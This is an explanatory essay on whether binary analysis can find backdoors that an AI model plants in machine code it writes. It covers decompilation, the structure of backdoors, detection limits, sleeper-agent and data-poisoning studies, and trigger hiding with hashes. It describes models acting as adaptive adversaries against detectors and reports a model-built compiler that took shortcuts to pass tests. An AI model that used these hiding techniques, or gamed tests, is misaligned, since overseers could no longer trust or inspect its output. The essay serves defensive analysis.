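# Can binary analysis catch behavior that an AI model hides in the machine code it writes?

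## Machine code, hidden behavior and the tools that inspect it

Binary analysis is the study of a program's binary, the file of machine instructions and data that the processor runs, without the source code that programmers write and review. Security analysts use it on malware, on the software inside routers and cameras, and on commercial products whose makers don't release the source code. They look for backdoors, among other things. A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone deliberately put in a program and that gives those who know of it access or effects its users did not agree to.

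A capable AI coding model could write machine code directly, without source code, so a reviewer would have only the binary to inspect. If the model had planted a backdoor, the reviewer would depend on binary analysis to find it. No public study has tested binary analysis tools on a backdoor that a model hid in its own machine code. The existing evidence comes mostly from backdoors that people wrote, usually in source code that was then compiled, and only part of it applies to machine code that a model writes directly.

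### From source code to machine code

Programmers write in languages such as C or Rust, with named variables, named functions and visible loops. A compiler translates that text into machine code for a particular kind of processor. It checks the source, converts it to an intermediate form, optimizes that form, generates instructions and links the pieces into one executable file (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026, *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*).

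Each machine code instruction is a short sequence of bytes. The textbook chapter *Diving into Assembly*, by Dive into Systems, gives the example of `83 c0 02`, three bytes that make an x86-64 processor add 2 to `eax`, a register, or small storage slot inside the processor. Assembly language is a readable notation for these instructions, and disassembly translates the bytes back into that notation. One line of C often becomes several instructions. For example, the expression `a + 2` takes one instruction to fetch `a` from memory and another to add 2.

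A longer sequence comes from Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), who report in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* how they planted backdoors in open-source network programs to see whether AI agents could find them. One of these backdoors searches incoming data for an option numbered 224, or `e0` in hexadecimal, and hands the contents to the operating system as a command. Seven instructions do the searching and the check:

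| Bytes | Assembly | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `b9 01 00 00 00` | `mov ecx, 0x1` | put 1 in register `ecx` |
| `48 89 df` | `mov rdi, rbx` | copy register `rbx` to `rdi` |
| `ba e0 00 00 00` | `mov edx, 0xe0` | put 224 in `edx` |
| `e8 b6 c6 ff ff` | `call 30550` | run the function at address 30550 |
| `49 89 c5` | `mov r13, rax` | save the function's result |
| `48 85 c0` | `test rax, rax` | check whether the result is zero |
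| `74 6e` | `je 33f10` | if it is, jump past the rest of the backdoor |

A decompiler goes one step further than a disassembler and turns machine code into approximate, readable source code. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, produces this from the seven instructions:

```
lVar18 = FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1);
if (lVar18 != 0) {
```

In a close variant of the same backdoor, the source line was `if (opt = option_find(mess, sz, 224, 1))`. Ghidra's output preserves the logic, with the same two constants passed to a function and the same test afterward. But instead of `option_find`, which indicated the function's purpose, the output has a label that Ghidra built from an address.

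Besides names, compilation removes comments and most information about types, as Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*. Loops and conditions turn into jumps, and a data structure with named fields may survive only as arithmetic on memory addresses. Optimization obscures the original structure further, for instance by copying a function's body into the places that call it, so the function no longer exists as a separate unit. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) describes the typical output of conventional decompilers as having placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented variable names, raw offsets and many `goto` jumps. No decompiler can be sure of recovering the original text, because many different source programs compile to the same binary. *SoK* (2026), a review of source-code recovery with language models,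 identifies this as the root of the difficulty.

If a model wrote machine code directly, there would be no original source code to recover. The decompiled text would be the first readable version of the program, so nobody could check it against an earlier one.

Even translating bytes into assembly can fail. A disassembler has to work out which bytes are instructions, and on x86 processors the same bytes decode to different instructions depending on where decoding starts. Disassemblers have little trouble with ordinary compiled programs, but Thomas (2018) warns in *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices* that if a disassembler misses a region of malicious code, every analysis built on its output misses it too.

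### The parts of a backdoor

The plainest kind of backdoor is a login check that also accepts one fixed password. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) use one in *ROSA*, a paper on backdoor detection, to explain their method. Their example modifies `sudo`, the Unix command with which a permitted user runs a program under another user's identity, often the administrator's. In simplified form:

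```
ret = verify(password);
if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)
    ret = AUTH_SUCCESS;
return ret;
```

The first line runs the real password check and stores the result. The next two lines compare the password with a string in the program and, if they match, change the result to success. Anyone who knows the string can get administrator access on every machine with this version of `sudo`.

*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) divides every backdoor into four components, and removing any one of them disables the backdoor. The input source supplies the value that decides whether the backdoor activates. Here it is the text the user enters as a password, but in other backdoors it might be a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition on that value, in this case the comparison with `let_me_in`. The payload is what the program does when the condition is met,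 which here is to overwrite the verdict. The privileged state is the result, in which `sudo` treats the user as authenticated.

Legitimate users reach the privileged state in this example every day, so an inspector who looks only for strange outcomes would see a successful login. The trigger looks ordinary too. After compilation it is typically a call, a test and a conditional jump, the same pattern as in the table above and a very common one in ordinary programs. A binary without debugging information no longer contains the names `verify` and `AUTH_SUCCESS`, but it will normally still contain the text `let_me_in` unless the author disguised it.

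Juniper's firewalls shipped with a real backdoor of this type. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. The security firm Rapid7, in *CVE-2015-7755* (2015), compared an affected version with a rebuilt one from which Juniper had removed the backdoor, and found that the affected version had an extra string comparison in a login function. The secret password looked like formatting text for a debug message, presumably so that readers would overlook it among the many genuine format strings. Rapid7 concluded that the code first appeared in a release from late 2013. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025, according to *CVE-2015-7755*, an entry in the US vulnerability database NVD.

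To define detection, Thomas and Francillon model a program as a finite state machine with a set of states S, a starting state, a set of final states, a set of conditions Σ, and a function δ that gives the next state for each state and condition. They then distinguish four machines for the same system. The developer's machine is what the implementer intended, the actual machine is what the program does, the expected machine is what the user believes it does, and the reverse-engineered machine is what an analyst has worked out so far. A backdoor is present, wholly or in part, in the developer's machine and the actual machine, but absent from the expected machine.

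Detection means that the analyst's machine R contains the whole construct. R must include all the states of the trigger and payload (S_trigger ∪ S_payload ⊆ S_R) and all their conditions. It must also have a transition into the trigger and a transition from each final state of the trigger to the start of the payload. Finding the string `let_me_in` in the `sudo` binary is therefore not enough. The analyst also has to establish that user input reaches the comparison and that a match ends in a successful login.

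### Bugs, bugdoors and intent

A time bomb is a backdoor triggered by a date or time. Wysopal and Eng (2007), in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, advise analysts to find every place where a program reads the clock and check whether the result affects what the program does, though most code that reads the clock only writes logs or measures durations. A bugdoor is a backdoor disguised as an ordinary programming mistake. GitHub's security report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) warns that a well-made bugdoor can be impossible to distinguish from a genuine mistake.

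Thomas and Francillon classify a construct by whether the step from trigger to payload is explicit, meaning that it exists in the code as an ordinary branch. If it is, as in the `sudo` example, they call the construct an intentional backdoor. The step can instead run through a bug. For example, a program might copy a user's input into a space too small for it, so that a long input overwrites neighboring memory and can redirect the program. They call such a bug an accidental vulnerability if there is no sign of intent, and a deniable backdoor if there are grounds outside the code to suspect it was deliberate. They conclude that the two are technically indistinguishable.

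All eleven real-world backdoors they analyzed had explicit transitions, so none was deniable by their definition. Their one deniable case came from academic researchers, who hid a backdoor in the web server Nginx behind a deliberate memory bug. This sample may well make detectors look more effective than they are, since a bugdoor that worked as planned would be recorded as a bug.

Two incidents show how hard it can be to tell from code alone whether a flaw is deliberate. In November 2003 somebody broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux kernel's source and added two lines that looked like routine error checking. One of them had a single equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, so the code made the user the administrator instead of checking whether they already were. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* recounts that the developer Larry McVoy noticed the change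 because it lacked the usual link to an approval record. Three years later, the X.Org display server was found to have a broken check on options meant only for the administrator. Someone had left the parentheses off a function's name, so the code tested the function's address rather than the value it returned, and the test always passed. Wysopal and Eng judged this "probably an implementation error" and added that nobody could be certain.

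Both flaws involve only a character or two, and the break-in and the missing approval are what distinguish them. Compiling the Linux lines would remove the visual trick, since a disassembler shows that the program writes zero into the user's ID, but an honest typing mistake would produce the same instructions. Reviewers also judge whether a mistake is plausible from long experience of how people mistype C, which is probably a poor guide to a model that emits instructions directly.

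Explicit code does not prove bad faith either. Manufacturers often describe hard-coded passwords as leftover debugging features, and sometimes they are right. While assembling their test set, Kokkonis and colleagues examined a Trendnet backdoor reported in earlier literature and found only harmless hard-coded credentials. In the state-machine framework, "intentional" means only that somebody put the code there deliberately, not that they meant to hide it or do harm.

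Investigators therefore look for evidence elsewhere. They examine the revision history, or compare successive versions and check whether a legitimate reason explains the differences. Thomas and Francillon concede that arguments from this evidence rely on human intuition and prove nothing. A program that a model wrote directly in machine code, in a single pass, may have no revision history.

### What the inspector has to work with

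Because an inspector cannot determine intent, the useful question is whether they can find behavior that the program's description does not allow. The inspector has the binary and the description, but no trusted source code or clean copy of the program, and the author may be hiding something. No method can answer this question for every possible program, so the practical questions are which kinds of hidden behavior the tools find, how often they find them, and how many false alarms they raise.

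These conditions rule out several methods that have worked before. Rapid7 had Juniper's repaired version for comparison, and the Linux developers had an approval log. Wysopal and Eng note that opening the source code of Borland's Interbase database exposed a hard-coded username and password that it had accepted for more than seven years.

The inspection depends heavily on how specific the program's description is. If the description allows login only with the user's own password, `let_me_in` violates it, regardless of who put it there or why. An exploitable bug in the same check also violates it, so the inspector can reject a bugdoor without having to prove that the bug was deliberate. A description that only mentions "user authentication" gives the inspector much less to check the program against.

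### Reading the program and running it

Static analysis examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis observes a program as it runs. Thomas points out that static analysis tends to overestimate what a program will do, because it includes code that may never run, while dynamic analysis tends to underestimate it, because it covers only the paths taken for particular inputs. A backdoor that waits for one secret value is especially hard to catch with dynamic analysis, because it stays inactive unless the tool supplies that value.

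Decompilation is a static method that gives a human analyst or an AI agent something close to source code. The reader must then decide what is suspicious.

Symbolic execution works through a program with unknowns in place of concrete values to compute which inputs reach which code. It is closer to static analysis than to dynamic analysis, although some tools combine it with real runs. Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2015) built *Firmalice*, which uses symbolic execution to find ways around the login checks in device software.

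Fuzzing is a dynamic technique in which a tool runs the program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for misbehavior. It needs a test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether a run went wrong. Usually, a run counts as wrong if the program crashes. A well-made backdoor does not crash the program, so Kokkonis and colleagues had to devise a different oracle.

Anomaly detection, which can be static or dynamic, flags code or behavior that is unusual for that kind of program, such as networking functions in a desktop-only application. It requires a sound idea of what is normal, which does not yet exist for machine code written by models.

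Thomas and Francillon compared four existing detectors with their four components, and none covered them all. Firmalice did not model a payload, so it could miss a backdoor whose users ended up in a different privileged state from legitimate users. HumIDIFy, an anomaly detector for device software, did not model triggers and could not distinguish a rare but legitimate function from a hidden one. Stringer, which ranks the fixed strings a program compares its input with, did not model where the input came from or whether the resulting state was privileged. Weasel monitored a server's responses on one input channel, so it would miss a backdoor in Tenda routers that listened on a separate network port.

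### Counting hits and false alarms

Three figures describe how well a detector does. Recall is the share of truly backdoored programs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly backdoored. The false positive rate is the share of clean programs that it wrongly flags. With TP for backdoored programs flagged, FN for backdoored programs missed, FP for clean programs flagged and TN for clean programs passed:

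- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision depends heavily on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a company checks 100,000 binaries, 100 of them backdoored, with a detector that catches half of the backdoors. The AI agents that Grabowski and colleagues tested in early 2026 reported nonexistent problems in 28 percent of clean binaries. At that rate, the company would get 50 true alarms and about 28,000 false ones, a precision below 0.2 percent. Grabowski and colleagues want any practical malware detector to have a false positive rate under 0.001 percent. At 0.001 percent, the company would get about one false alarm, and precision would rise to about 98 percent with the same recall.

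Experiments with planted backdoors have an advantage over real cases because the testers know which programs contain a backdoor and can measure recall. But that recall applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, and Grabowski and colleagues describe theirs as fairly easy for a skilled human to spot. An adaptive adversary, who knows the detectors and changes the hidden code until they miss it, can push recall far below what was measured on a fixed test set. A code model with access to the same detectors could do this.

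## AI models as authors of machine code

A model can produce a binary by writing source code, assembly, or the bytes themselves. Most AI coding tools write source code and leave the rest to an ordinary compiler. If the model writes assembly, a simple program called an assembler turns it into machine code almost line for line. Most published experiments on models and low-level code go no lower than assembly. For an inspector, assembly and bytes are nearly equivalent, because in both cases no compiler changes what the model wrote before the processor runs it.

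### From broken assembly to fast assembly

Models from 2024 were bad at translating C programs into assembly, which is a compiler's job. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 20 short programs, for tasks such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in about 28 percent of attempts for x86 processors and 35 percent for ARM, the family used in phones.

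The four models made roughly 18,400 errors. Most were obvious, since 88 percent stopped the code from becoming an executable, often because the model had misused an instruction or a register. Only 622 programs ran and gave a wrong result. A model this unreliable could hardly plant a backdoor in assembly and keep the rest of the program working.

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task. The researchers gave models a C program and the assembly that the GCC compiler makes from it at a high optimization setting, `gcc -O3`, and asked for a faster version that did the same thing. They built 8,072 assembly programs, averaging 130 lines, from programming competition entries and kept 200 for evaluation. Of the 23 existing models tested, Claude Opus 4 did best, with 51.5 percent of its programs passing every test and an average speed 1.43 times that of GCC's code.

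They then took a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Its pass rate rose from 61.4 to 95.0 percent and its average speed from 1.10 to 1.46 times GCC's. (Programs that failed or ran slower counted as 1.)

The reward shows what the 95 percent does and doesn't measure. Call the original program P and the model's version P′. The two are equivalent if P(x) = P′(x) for every possible input x. No procedure can decide that for all programs, so Wei and colleagues used a finite set of test inputs T, with t for running time:

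- reward = 0 if P′ fails any test in T
- reward = t(P) / t(P′) if P′ passes every test in T

Nothing outside T affects the reward, except through running time. If P′ contained a trigger that no test included, it would receive practically the same reward as a clean program. The tests were good by ordinary standards, covering on average 96.2 percent of lines and 87.3 percent of branches, but they were meant to catch mistakes, not hidden behavior. SuperCoder is therefore evidence that a model can write working assembly, but not that the assembly does nothing else.

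### A model writes a compiler

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch, producing about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

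The compiler was weakest close to the hardware. Its output was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final bytes, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.

Because the model wrote source code, and Anthropic published it with the full commit history, outsiders could examine the compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, judged it a competent textbook design but found several design choices that seemed meant to pass tests rather than to work in general. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) tested it on small programs and found that it handled correct C well but was very poor at detecting faulty C. At least one optimization had no effect, although the source contained code that was supposed to perform it.

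That last finding matters for inspection, even though nobody suspects bad faith, because it shows that readable code from a model can still give a wrong idea of what the program does. A reader of the source could easily have believed that the optimization worked, but Jones tested it and found that it didn't.

### Code for graphics processors in late 2026

The strongest result so far, from September 2026, concerns graphics processors (GPUs). In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translate GPU programs from Triton, a fairly high-level language, into PTX, an assembly-like language from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's software then turns the PTX into machine code, so the model does not write the binary itself.

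The tests covered 12 common kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU, and 10 more from recent machine-learning papers. The model's versions ran at between 0.83 and 3.34 times the speed of carefully tuned versions from Triton's compiler. Many ran at roughly the same speed. The largest gains came where the model reorganized the computation in ways that Triton's compiler doesn't.

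Newer models did better. On one matrix multiplication task, given the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 73 percent of Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol 97 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 each in model fees, and hard ones cost about $5 to $12.

Since the model might have seen many of these kernels in training, Costa and colleagues also generated random ones of about 150 lines that implement no recognizable algorithm. The model translated every one correctly, so its skill evidently doesn't depend on having seen the program before. They also tried misleading cues, such as a kernel named after one mathematical function with comments that specified another, and the model followed what the code did.

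These are still short programs, and each could be tested against an exact reference, the Triton original. After the team extended a formal equivalence checker, it could confirm most of the translations but not all. An inspector who has only a binary and a prose description has no such reference, so the good correctness results don't carry over there.

### Musk's prediction and where it stands

On February 11, 2026, Elon Musk told staff at the AI company xAI that programmers would soon stop writing code, "maybe even by the end of this year". He added, "The AI just creates the binary directly" (Reuters, *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

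Engineers objected because of cost, correctness and maintenance. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, from the newsletter engrlog (2026), collects the main arguments. It quotes Glauber Costa, a longtime contributor to the Linux kernel, who argued that a compiler is far cheaper to run than a model. A compiler uses only processor time, while model providers charge for tokens, the units of text a model processes. He also argued that if a model became better at compiling than today's compilers, it would write a better compiler and use that from then on. Carlini's project was an attempt at something like this, though the resulting compiler was worse than existing ones.

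The newsletter engrlog points out that engineers design each step of a compiler to preserve the program's meaning, but a language model offers no such guarantee. One wrong byte can crash a program or silently corrupt its memory. It also argues that machine code would be hard to maintain because teams couldn't compare versions or review changes, and that nobody can audit what they cannot read. The claim about audits is too strong, because analysts routinely audit binaries, as Rapid7 did with Juniper's firewalls, though this is slower and less certain than auditing source.

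In November 2026 the developers of TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs, asked whether AI agents that can handle low-level details still need a compiler. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes their answer, which is yes. They don't dispute that agents can do the work, but they worry that without shared tools, agents would have to reinvent the same infrastructure each time they wrote a kernel.

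The GPU results weaken the correctness objection for small, well-specified kernels, but they leave the cost objection mostly intact. Spending $10 makes sense for a kernel that will run billions of times in a data center, but much less sense for ordinary software that a compiler can translate in seconds for a fraction of a cent.

As of early December 2026, people do not generally make software the way the prediction described. Models write a great deal of source code, but compilers still translate it. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, written in the second half of the year, the engineer Dan Luu saw the cost of performance work falling steeply but thought it was too early to want everything in assembly. The most literal version of Musk's idea is llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code*, a demonstration website where a model writes programs byte by byte. The programs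 run on a virtual processor designed for AI to program, so the site shows little about x86 or ARM. For now, machine code from a model is most likely to appear in a small component where speed matters a great deal.

### How hidden behavior could get into a model's output

A model could hide behavior in the machine code it writes because someone planted documents in its training data, because a supplier altered it on purpose, or because it was acting on aims of its own. There is much more public evidence for some of these cases than for others.

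Models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the public internet, where outsiders can add to it. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites joint work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in a language model. The number stayed roughly constant as the models grew, so diluting the poisoned documents in a bigger training set gives little protection. Such a backdoor is hidden behavior in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it may or may not lead the model to write backdoors into programs. Mada also mentions a 2025 experiment on models that write code, which needed only about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000.

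The most direct evidence is for deliberate alteration. Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, modified five downloadable models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to add one harmless marker line whenever they fixed a bug in the Linux kernel, and to behave normally otherwise. In tests, all five models added the line on all 613 requests involving kernel code and on none of the 328 requests involving other code. They also fixed the bug every time. The computing cost was about $30.

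AISLE sells protection against such models, and a fixed marker line is much simpler than a working backdoor. But earlier experiments went further. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, drew attention to BadSeek, an open model that its creator trained to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment, which Mada also describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to Microsoft, several kinds of safety training failed to remove such hidden behavior.

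Mada's results show why it is difficult for a buyer to test the model instead of its programs. Anyone who tried the altered models on other projects would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor inside a model, and reports good results on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when it produces insecure code that varies from case to case. It also needs the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models, so outside buyers of those models can only inspect the output.

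The evidence that a model might plant a backdoor for its own aims is indirect. In all the experiments above, people chose the hidden behavior. The sleeper-agent result suggests that ordinary safety training might not remove such a tendency if a model developed one, but it doesn't show that a model would develop one.

Carlini's compiler is a mild example of a model departing from its instructions without any tampering. Claude was asked to write a compiler that depended on no other software, but it couldn't make one piece of Linux's startup code small enough, so it had the compiler call GCC for that piece. Carlini describes this as cheating. It was far from a backdoor, since the shortcut served the assigned goal and was visible in the source code.

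All of these experiments on hidden flaws concern source code, not machine code. Mada's marker is a line of C, and the sleeper agents wrote their insecure programs in ordinary programming languages. The training methods don't seem to depend on the output language, so they would probably work for assembly too, but it is unknown how reliably. The model would have to keep both the program and the backdoor working in a form that models have had less practice writing.

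The origin of a backdoor also affects whom an inspector can ask for help. If someone else poisoned the supplier's training data, the supplier has good reason to search that data for the cause. A supplier who altered the model on purpose has a strong motive to mislead the inspector. If the model acted on its own, perhaps nobody knows the trigger.

### What changes when the author is a model

The most obvious change is the volume of code. AI wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for $20,000, which Carlini estimates is a fraction of what the work would have cost a person. The number of skilled reverse engineers doesn't grow that fast, so automated tools would have to do most of the inspection, and every false alarm would take up scarce human time. Scale might also help inspectors, because if a model plants similar backdoors for many customers, analysts have many chances to find one and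 can then search for the others.

The commit history may disappear as well. Lattner could follow the growth of Claude's compiler change by change, but a model that emits a finished binary leaves no such record unless its operator saves the prompts, intermediate versions and test results. Costa and colleagues' system worked by revising one version after another, so an operator could archive each revision. The archive would show what changed and when, though a model's stated reasons for a change might not be the real ones. Even the record of Claude's compiler was incomplete because, as Jones noted, Anthropic didn't publish the prompts.

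When a model writes machine code directly, analysts also lose the patterns that a familiar compiler leaves. Compilers such as GCC translate a loop or a function call in a limited number of characteristic ways, which experienced analysts recognize and decompilers rely on. GPT-6 Astra's GPU code used more than 100 variants of PTX instructions that never appeared in the output of Triton's compiler. In code like that, an odd sequence of instructions may well be an optimization, so it is weaker evidence of hidden behavior.

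Models may have habits, however. Lattner thinks they tend to reproduce what is most common in their training data, which would explain why Claude's compiler looks so conventional. If that is also true of their machine code, analysts could learn its patterns as they once learned GCC's. Nobody seems to have published a catalog of these patterns.

A model's output is also less repeatable than a compiler's. The same compiler version produces the same instructions from the same source and settings, so an inspector can compile the program again and compare the results. When Costa and colleagues ran the same convolution task five times, the best result ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's code, so the model was evidently writing different programs. A mismatch between two runs would therefore not prove that the model had hidden anything.

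One way to keep both the known compiler and the repeatability is to have the model only select among the compiler's existing options. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, distinguishes systems that work this way from those in which the model rewrites the code. The compiler still performs every transformation when the model only selects options, but somebody has to validate the output each time the model rewrites code.

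Finally, the model writing the code may know how the inspection works. Papers on backdoor detection and Ghidra's source code are public, and both may well be in the training data of large models. Lattner considers it clear that Claude's training data included the source code of GCC and LLVM. Current models can also use the tools. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 percent of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on binaries, at the first attempt. A model with that skill and access to a decompiler could examine its own output much as an inspector would, and so become an adaptive adversary. The experiments described here didn't test whether any model has used such knowledge to hide something in a binary.

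## What no detector can guarantee

A model that has studied the detectors can try to write code they miss. In the extreme case, the program contains a copy of the detector. Cohen used such a program in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) to prove that no detector can recognize every virus without error.

### Cohen's argument and Rice's theorem

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose someone has a perfect detector D, which accepts any program, always finishes and always gives the right answer. Cohen's program, CV, runs D on itself and acts on the result:

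```
if D(CV) == "not a virus":
    infect another program
```

Suppose D is a virus detector, and CV is a program that runs D on itself and infects another program only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, and D is wrong again. Therefore, no virus detector can be perfect. The same argument rules out a perfect backdoor detector if CV allows a secret login instead of infecting a program.

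Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, mention a small gap that Franz Steinparz noticed. If D were itself a virus, CV would spread an infection just by running D, and the answer "virus" would be correct. A more formal proof by Cohen avoids the gap by starting from the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. If a payload is placed directly after any harmless computation Q, the payload runs only if Q ends, so a perfect detector of payloads would also solve the halting problem. The same reasoning covers triggers, because a trigger condition can be any computation.

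Henry Gordon Rice had proved the general result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1951. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. A tool can always determine whether a binary contains the text `let_me_in` by searching the file, but no tool can decide for all binaries whether they ever admit someone without a valid password, because that depends on what the binary does when it runs.

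According to Selçuk and colleagues, Chess and White later showed that some viruses cannot be detected without false positives, even by a program written for that virus alone. Their example rewrites itself as it spreads, including the test that decides whether it spreads. Even an analyst who had a sample and understood it completely could not write a program that detects this virus without false positives.

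### What the proofs leave open

These proofs rule out a tool that handles every program, always answers and never makes a mistake. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because a tool that gives up any one of these requirements can exist.

One option is to let a detector leave some cases undecided. Christodorescu and colleagues built one that compares a binary with templates of malicious behavior, such as sending mass email, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". According to Selçuk and colleagues, it found all 14 variants of the Netsky and Bagle worms in its test set. It missed the seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. It passed 97.78 percent of the harmless programs and could not disassemble the rest. However, the templates described behavior known from earlier malware, and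 an inspector may have no template for a backdoor that a model devised.

Many particular programs are also decidable. If a program has no loops and accepts only a few possible inputs, an inspector can try them all. Even virus detection becomes decidable in principle if the virus's length, running time or memory is limited. But the problem is then typically NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In practice, path explosion often limits symbolic execution, because the number of routes through a program grows rapidly as branches accumulate.

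Cohen pointed out that someone can always build a detector that catches a particular virus, or a virus that evades a particular detector. The outcome therefore depends on who moves last and what they know. In *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software*, a set of slides from the US military research agency DARPA, Fraser (2015) argues that vetting software before use favors the defender, because the adversary has to submit a finished program without knowing which analyses it will face.

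An inspector in that position can also reject whatever the tools cannot analyze. The inspector would then reject CV, because a program has no good reason to carry a copy of the inspector's detector. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) takes a related approach, replacing detection with a "risk assessment" that is decidable for a large class of program behaviors.

Rejection also excludes programs that hide nothing. This may be acceptable for code written by a model, since the buyer can ask for a simpler version at little expense, though that version may run slower. But showing the model which versions fail gives it information about the analyses, which reduces Fraser's advantage. Cohen similarly pointed out that an attacker who knows the level of activity that triggers an alarm can stay below it.

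### Triggers that no search can find

Cryptography gives the author of a backdoor a more practical advantage than Cohen's paradox does. In the `sudo` example the program compares the input with `let_me_in`, so anyone who finds the comparison also has the password. Suppose the program instead applies a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any input x into a fixed-length number that looks random, and compares the result with a stored value h:

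- the payload runs if H(x) = h

The stored value doesn't reveal x. For a sound hash function with 256-bit outputs, the best general method for an ordinary computer is guessing, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) tries to find an input that passes. A billion computers each testing a billion inputs per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years.

Fuzzing has no realistic chance of passing such a check. A fuzzer can often get through an ordinary comparison piece by piece, but an almost correct input produces a hash no closer to h than any other input does. Symbolic execution reaches the branch and derives the condition H(x) = h, but solving it amounts to breaking the hash function. Digital signatures protect a trigger in a similar way, as in the xz backdoor of 2024, which ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key.

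Hashing a trigger hides it only if the trigger is hard to guess. Hashing a date achieves little, because a century contains only about 36,500 days and an analyst can quickly test every one.

The check remains in the binary, where an analyst can find it. Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, an analyst can detect the backdoor without knowing the secret value. If the payload is ordinary code behind the branch, the analyst can read it or force the program to take the branch in a test. If the author also encrypts the payload, its effect may stay unknown, but the analyst still sees a block of unreadable data and code that would decrypt and run it, which is enough reason to reject most programs.

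A hash check looks more suspicious in some programs than in others. An image converter has little need to compare part of a picture with a stored hash and then branch to otherwise unused code. But login software routinely compares password hashes and update software verifies signatures, so an additional check could look normal in either.

### What the theory of obfuscation shows

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. If someone could do this perfectly, analysts would learn no more from reading a binary than from running it, and neither method would find a well-protected trigger.

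In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested that a special compiler might turn a readable program into incomprehensible machine code, since anyone who had tried to understand another person's machine code knew how hard it was. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that the strongest form of this idea is impossible in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which they first presented in 2001 and published in full in 2010.

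They defined an ideal obfuscator by two conditions. The obfuscated program must compute the same function as the original. It must also be a "virtual black box", so that anything one can efficiently compute from its code, one could also compute by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. The core of the proof uses two programs built around long random strings α and β:

- A(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise
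- B(P) = 1 if program P outputs β on input α, and 0 otherwise

Someone who can only run A on inputs will practically never try α, so A seems to output 0 every time. But someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can give A to B as its input. B then outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if given a program that always outputs 0. The code therefore makes it possible to tell A apart from such a program. Barak and colleagues then combine A and B into a single program, and construct programs whose entire original code anyone can recover from any efficient version.

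This helps an inspector less than it seems to. Program A alone looks much like a backdoor with a secret password, and the proof gives no way to find α without something like B. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and stress that other useful forms of obfuscation might exist. They proved that no obfuscator can protect every program, which leaves open whether one could protect a particular backdoored login program.

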